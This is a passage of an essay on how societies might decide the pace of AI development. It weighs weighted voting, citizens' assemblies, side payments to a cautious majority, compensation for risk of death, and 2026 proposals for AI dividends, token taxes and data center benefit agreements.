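If each of the hundred people had one extra vote to use on any of four issues, the 36 might all use theirs to keep the present pace, for a total of 72. If the 64 divided theirs evenly among the issues, slowing down would get 16 extra votes and win by 80 to 72. The 36 could win only if fewer than 8 of the 64 used their extra vote on AI. A minority smaller than a third of the voters could never win, however strongly it felt, because doubling its votes would still leave it behind. In the AP-NORC poll, about 35% thought the pace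 was right or too slow, just enough to have a chance. In Pew's February poll, 21% thought so.

This limit protects the majority from a few people with extreme stakes, and from collusion, because nobody can cast more than two votes. But as with an ordinary majority vote, very large stakes count no more than fairly large ones.

Citizens' assemblies deal with the problem of misjudged odds more directly. Organisers invite a random sample of the public to spend several days or weekends hearing from experts, questioning them and discussing what to do. Members can ask why experts' estimates of the risk differ so much, which they couldn't do on a ballot. They can also propose options that the organisers left out.

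The approach already has some use in AI governance. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* is an essay series on the subject. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) lists consultations before the French AI Action Summit, public engagement in Chile, and a global assembly on climate and food security that had just finished its international sessions. Davies (2024), in *OpenGovHub discussion*, introduced an event on five proposals for involving citizens from around the world in decisions about AI. An assembly drawn from many countries could discuss a slowdown that no single electorate has the right to decide, but governments could ignore its conclusions.

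In an assembly, people can show how much they care by arguing their case. A person with a serious illness can explain how a year's delay would harm him, and the others can decide how much weight to give that. Nothing stops people from exaggerating, and confident speakers may sway the group more than people with more at stake. Whoever chooses the assembly's experts has much of the same power as someone who writes a ballot.

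An assembly is also much smaller than a survey sample, so it is even more likely to miss people in rare situations. The organisers can invite such people as witnesses, but must identify them first.

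## Paying the cautious majority to accept a faster pace

Voting rules that take into account how strongly people feel would let the 36 people who prefer the present pace of AI development outvote the 64 who want to slow down. The 36 could also pay the 64 to accept the present pace. Economists call this kind of compensation a side payment.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a policy by whether the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and landowners poorer, and he counted it as an improvement if the people who gained could have made up the landowners' losses. He thought that whether anyone should actually pay the landowners was a political question.

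The present pace passes this test. Compensating the 64 in full costs $6,400, and the 36 gain $9,400. If the 36 each contributed about 68 cents of every dollar they gain, 28 of them would pay about $34 each and the other 8 about $681 each. The 64 would be as well off as under a slowdown, and the 36 would keep a total of $3,000.

The test requires only that the payment be possible, so it gives the same result as comparing the two totals. If nobody pays, the 64 lose $100 each. Hicks hoped that people who lose from one policy would gain from others, so that over time most people would be better off without any payments. This is plausible for tariffs and roads, but someone killed by an AI catastrophe can't gain from later policies.

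### Buying a bare majority

A politician who only needs to win a vote has no reason to compensate everyone. The present pace has 36 supporters and needs 15 more for a majority of 51. Paying 15 opponents just over $100 each would cost about $1,500, and the other 49 would each lose $100 without compensation. Paying people for their votes is illegal, so the offer would have to be a benefit for a particular group, such as a tax credit for workers in one industry.

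This kind of majority is easy to break up. If each of the 15 will receive $101 when the present pace wins, they are only $1 better off than under a slowdown. The 49 could win back the two they need by offering each a little more than $1. The 36 could then raise their offer, and so on. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed in 1996 that a side that makes its offers first may do best to buy more than a bare majority, because its opponents then have to win back more people. Competition can therefore spread payments more widely, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone who loses will receive one.

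The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted a rule that would stop majorities from imposing costs on everyone else. Wagner (2008), in *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, explains that Wicksell imagined a parliament chosen by proportional representation, so that it resembled the population, and required to decide unanimously. People would then pay taxes only for things they were willing to support. He later relaxed the requirement to three-quarters or seven-eighths, because unanimity would take too much bargaining.

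This table shows how many of the 64 would have to be persuaded to accept the present pace under each rule. The last column applies if the 64 have the right to refuse the present pace and each would need at least $200 to accept it.

| Votes required | People to pay | People who lose and get nothing | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (majority) | 15 | 49 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
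| 75 (three-quarters) | 39 | 25 | $3,900 | $7,800 |
| 88 (seven-eighths) | 52 | 12 | $5,200 | $10,400 |
| 100 (unanimity) | 64 | 0 | $6,400 | $12,800 |

At $200 per person, the 36 could afford to get three-quarters of the group to agree, but not seven-eighths or everyone, because their gains are only $9,400.

Requiring unanimity would also be a problem at $100 each, because after paying 63 people the 36 would have $3,100 left, and the last person could demand nearly all of it. According to Econlib, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock concluded in *The Calculus of Consent* that unanimity is unworkable in practice and considered modified versions that they called "workable unanimity".

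A high threshold also favours whatever happens when there is no agreement. If that is a slowdown, the 36 have to pay 52 people to reach the 88 votes that the seven-eighths rule requires. If it is the present pace, they don't have to pay anyone, because the 64 are 24 votes short of changing it.

The result of Kaldor's test also depends on the starting point. If the group has already slowed down, returning to the present pace fails the test if each of the 64 wants $200 to accept it, because that totals $12,800 and the 36 would pay only $9,400. If the group is still at the present pace, slowing down also fails, because the 64 would pay only $6,400 and the 36 would want at least $9,400 to accept it. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and then its reversal can pass too.

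### Paying for a risk of death

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies a payment of about $100,000 per person for a 1% risk of death. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, more than the roughly $30 trillion the country produces in a year. Paying only the roughly 170 million adults who think AI is developing too fast would cost $17 trillion but leave out children, who face the same risk and can't consent to it.

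The gains from AI might eventually cover even $34 trillion in compensation. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, as in Jones's second model, the extra output would total more than $34 trillion within five years. But most of it would arrive after the country had taken the risk, and compensation for a risk of death has to be paid beforehand, because the dead can't receive it and an extinction would leave nobody to pay it.

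Making companies liable for the harm they cause doesn't solve the problem. A company whose AI system killed a million people would owe $10 trillion at $10 million per life, which is more than even Nvidia is worth.

Paying in advance has a different limit. Until growth speeds up, a country can only move its existing income from some people to others, or borrow from abroad. If the government taxed everyone $10,000 and sent everyone $10,000, the payments would compensate nobody. The money has to come from people who expect to gain a lot from AI, and they may not have enough. Even if the shareholders of every leading AI company gave up all their shares, the proceeds would probably fall well short of $34 trillion.

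Smaller risks require much less compensation. If faster AI development added a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, compensation would be $100 per person, or $34 billion in total. Whether a deal is affordable therefore depends mostly on how large people think the risk is, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

### Promises that a later government can break

Paying people over many years would let the gains from AI fund the compensation, but this works only if people believe the money will come. Suppose the 36 promise to pay the 64 next year, and the 64 think there is a 50% chance that they will. Each of the 64 would need a promise of $200 to make up for losing $100. The total promised would be $12,800, which is more than the 36 gain, so there is no deal even if the 36 intend to pay. A deal is possible only if the 64 put the chance of payment at 68% or higher.

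People have some reason to doubt such promises. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Its authorisation lapsed in 2022, and it stopped taking new cases even though imports continued. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, but in 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half.

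The 36 could make their promise more credible by handing over shares or putting cash in an account they don't control. A later government could then break the promise only by taking people's property, which is harder than ending a programme.

### When an offer looks like a bribe

Some people become less willing to accept a risk when offered money for it. The best-known evidence comes from Switzerland, where the government was looking for a place to store nuclear waste. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a 1993 survey that asked 305 residents whether they would accept a repository in their community. About 50.8% said yes. The researchers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament paid every resident between $2,175 and $6,525 a year in compensation. Support fell to 24.6%.

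The size of the offer made no significant difference. The researchers made a higher offer to everyone who had refused, and only one person accepted.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the drop with a model in which a person chooses how much support $S$ to give a project, such as by voting for it, in order to maximise

$$p(S)\,[B - C + E] + D(E,S) - K(S)$$

Here $p(S)$ is the chance that the project goes ahead, $B$ and $C$ are the person's benefits and costs if it does, $E$ is the payment, $D$ is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and $K$ is the effort of giving support. A larger payment raises the first term, which makes the person more willing to support the project. But it can also reduce $D$, because accepting a danger for money feels less like a sacrifice for the country. Support falls if the second effect is larger.

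In a national vote on AI, one voter might change $p$, the chance of a faster pace, by 1 in 10 million, so a $1,000 payment adds only a hundredth of a cent to the expected gain from voting for a faster pace. Whether voters regard the payment as a fair share of the profits or as a bribe could therefore matter more than its size.

The study has weaknesses as a guide to AI. The payments were hypothetical, and respondents might have taken a large one as a sign that the repository was dangerous, although few said so when the researchers asked. Swiss residents may also have felt a duty to store waste from power stations that served the whole country. Americans who think AI companies are endangering them for profit probably feel no such duty, so paying them would destroy less goodwill.

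Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. Offering yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a local repository. Nevadans' willingness to accept one depended on how serious they thought the risk was to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely. The researchers suggested strict federal standards and local control over the repository's operation. The equivalent for AI might be outside safety tests and a public power to stop a release.

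Compensation has worked better in other cases. In a randomised choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found in 2022 that people were less willing to accept nuclear power when they faced the prospect of a waste repository nearby. They concluded that some people want the benefits of nuclear energy without accepting the drawbacks, and that economic incentives reduce this problem. The Swiss public also seems fairly comfortable with paying a host region. In a survey described in gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% agreed with a reward for the region as long as it was not excessive. But most respondents would not have lived near the site, and agreeing that others deserve money is different from accepting a risk in return for it.

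People have also accepted money to move away from a hazard. In 2002, American Electric Power paid about $20 million to buy out most of the village of Cheshire, Ohio, whose residents had complained about pollution from the company's power station. The deal worked because the residents could move away, which nobody can do to escape a risk of extinction.

### Lost work and catastrophe need different payments

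Many people who want AI to slow down fear for their jobs, and compensating them is much easier than compensating people who fear a catastrophe. A worker who loses her job is alive to receive the money, her loss can be measured from her wages, and the companies that gained from replacing her still exist to pay. Wage insurance, for example, covers part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one. If a translator's earnings fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year, it could pay her half of the difference, or $10,000 a year. The money can come after the loss, so the government doesn't have to know in advance who will lose their jobs.

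A compensation programme can't make up for every loss, since people may value their profession for more than the pay. It may also have trouble telling whether AI or something else caused a layoff. But unemployment insurance deals with similar problems every year.

Compensation for lost work could be enough to change the result of a vote. Suppose 30 of the 64 cautious voters fear only for their jobs and the other 34 fear a catastrophe. If the 36 who prefer the present pace spend $3,000 on wage insurance worth $100 to each of the 30, those 30 no longer mind which pace wins. If all 30 abstain, the present pace wins by 36 to 34, and the 34 who fear a catastrophe bear the risk without compensation.

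Such a result would show only that the 30 had stopped worrying about their wages, but a government could misread it as evidence that people had accepted the danger.

### Dividends, wealth funds and token taxes

Politicians and AI companies made many proposals for sharing AI wealth in 2026. Almost all of them concern lost work or inequality.

The largest proposal is a June bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the fund holding that stake would be worth about $7 trillion and pay a first yearly dividend of 5%, or about $1,000 for everyone in the country. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that the proposal includes money for housing and other public needs. Osmonbekov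 (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes the plan as a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If a 50% stake is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion, so the estimate almost certainly covers more than those three.

OpenAI proposed its own version in April. The Next Web (2026) describes a nationally managed Public Wealth Fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would invest in AI firms and other businesses and distribute the returns to citizens. It compares the proposed fund to Alaska's. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It is not settled how much the companies would contribute or how much each citizen would receive.

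A bill in the House of Representatives would tax AI companies instead of taking shares in them. According to Osmonbekov, companies would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens their systems process (the small units of data that AI models work with) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care. Tying the rate to unemployment makes the tax work like insurance, because it raises more money when more people need help. Bill Gates has also called for a tax on AI tokens and robots, and the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company was willing to pay 10%.

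Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar mixture in June. It includes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains (Hogg 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*).

In October, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit if its stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, and the fund might give money to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations". The only problem it gives as an example is instability for workers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* values the first 5% at between $75 billion and $100 billion, based on estimates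 of the company's value after it goes public. Elon Musk promised every child in America a share in his company SpaceX, a pledge Reuters valued at about $11 billion, or roughly $150 per child.

These payments are small compared with what would compensate people for a serious risk of death. The next table converts each payment into the risk of death it would compensate for, valuing a life at $10 million. The token tax row assumes a 3% tax on $100 billion of revenue, and the Anthropic row assumes the fund pays out 5% of its value each year.

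| Payment | Per American per year | Yearly risk of death it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend from Sanders's fund | About $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Payout from Anthropic's fund | $11–15 | Less than 1 in 600,000 |
| Token tax, if the government paid it out as cash | About $9 | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| Compensation for a 1% risk spread over ten years | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Sanders's dividend would cover a tenth of the compensation for a 1% risk spread over ten years, and funding the dividend would take half the ownership of the largest AI companies.

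#### Whether the payments depend on the pace

A payment changes how people vote on the pace only if it depends on the outcome, as a dividend linked to the value of AI companies does. If a slowdown reduced their value by 10%, Sanders's yearly dividend would fall by $100 a person. If the $100 that each of the 64 would pay for a slowdown is also a yearly sum, they would no longer care which side won.

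The same link could work against safety, because voters who own part of the AI industry might oppose a costly safety rule that they would have supported without the dividend. That could be efficient if they understood the risk, since they would be weighing it against money they stood to lose. But a yearly cheque is much easier to notice than a small change in the chance of a disaster. Sanders's bill partly addresses this by giving the commission that manages the fund the power to block company decisions that hurt the public.

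Sanders isn't offering the dividend in return for a faster pace. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that he and Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the token tax, also introduced bills to pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a federal safety review was in place. Amodei has also called for the industry to pace itself. President Trump comes closer to offering an exchange, since he opposes a slowdown and wants AI companies to share their wealth. In *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, Huamani (2026) quotes his prediction that "giving back" to the public would make AI "very popular".

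#### Pledges and laws

Company pledges are weaker than laws because the companies decide what to do with the money. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic's fund will be a limited-liability company. Unlike a charitable foundation, it won't have to spend a minimum amount each year and can disclose less. It can also pay individuals directly in ways a charity could not. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, saw the announcement as a statement of what the company plans to do, not what it is already doing. Anthropic said it would publish more about the fund's governance in the following months.

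The laws are a long way from passing. Lau and colleagues thought it was unclear what the new Democratic majorities would do about AI, and Trump could veto a bill he disliked.

#### Spending the money on safety instead

Sanders's plan would pay out $350 billion a year in dividends, a little over 1% of US output. The government could spend the same sum on making AI safer. At $10 million per life, the safety spending would be worth more to people than the cash if it cut each person's yearly risk of death by more than 1 in 10,000. Jones found that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even when he gave no weight to the welfare of future generations.

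Safety spending also avoids some of the problems with payments. It protects people who would refuse any amount of money, and it doesn't look like a bribe. But it would do little for someone who has lost her job, and nobody knows how much risk $350 billion would remove.

### What data center developers offer towns

Data center developers already pay communities to accept their projects. They often do this through a community benefit agreement, a contract in which the developer promises a town benefits such as jobs, road repairs or money for schools, usually in return for local support. After the local votes of November 2026, the National Law Review advised developers to offer clear community benefits early and to consider paying for their own electrical infrastructure.

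Compensation suits these disputes. In the earlier example, a data center was worth $200 million to AI users and cost 5,000 residents $10,000 each. If the developer could collect at least $50 million of that value from its customers, it could fully compensate the residents and still build the data center. Compensation is also practical because the residents are few and easy to find, they can see most of the harm, and the town can refuse the offer.

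Developers may do best to prevent the harm that worries people most, higher electricity bills. In a June 2026 poll of 4,531 people reported by Reuters (2026), 77% were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found that the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August. Only 21% thought they were mostly bad for local tax revenue, and about as many thought they were mostly good for it. An offer to protect household bills therefore addresses a more common objection than a promise of tax revenue.

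Polls suggest that such offers would work. Boise State Public Radio's *A new study shows public opposition to data centers could change* (2026) reports a survey by Yale researchers in which 74% of respondents said they would be more supportive of data centers if developers helped offset their home electricity costs. Some of that 74% might still oppose data centers, only less strongly. The nonprofit Rewiring America, which worked on the report, suggested offsetting the costs with heat pumps, rooftop solar panels and home batteries, which it promotes, so it had a reason to welcome the result. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, describes a poll in which support for statewide bans on new data centers softened if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm.

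Landes reports that the White House has obtained voluntary commitments from companies on power supply, infrastructure costs and community investment under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Residents who doubt a voluntary pledge will discount it, just as the 64 discounted a promise of payment next year. A contract the town can enforce in court, or a state rule on electricity prices, should be worth more to them. New Jersey and Virginia are considering rules that would stop data centers from passing the cost of their extra power to other customers.

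These deals cover only local harm. If a town of 5,000 accepts $10,000 a person for a data center that helps speed up AI, its residents have agreed to the noise and the loss of land. Everyone else in the country would share any added risk of a catastrophe without having been paid or having agreed to it. A developer could fully compensate every town that hosts a data center and still leave most people who want AI to slow down worse off.

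### Testing whether payment changes views on pace

No published survey appears to have tested whether an offer of money would change people's views on the pace of AI development. The data center polls come closest, but people can want lower electricity bills without caring how fast AI improves. Support for taxing AI companies also doesn't show that people would accept a faster pace in return, since they might want both the money and a slowdown.

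Researchers could test this by randomly dividing respondents into groups. One group would choose between a one-year delay to new AI systems and no delay. A second would make the same choice, but with a payment of $1,000 a year to every American if there was no delay. If 64% of the first group chose the delay, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a fall to 59% in the second.

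Other groups should see different amounts and descriptions. Some could read that the $1,000 was their share of AI profits, and others that it was compensation for a small added risk of death. If support for the delay fell with the first description but not the second, that would suggest people will accept money as a share of AI profits but not as compensation for risk. If support rose with the second description, that would repeat the Swiss result.

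The survey should also vary who makes the promise, such as Congress, an AI company or a fund that already holds the money, to measure how much distrust reduces the value of an offer. It should ask respondents whether they worry more about their jobs or about a catastrophe, since a payment might persuade only those worried about their jobs. Another group could read that the government would instead spend the same money on reducing the risk.
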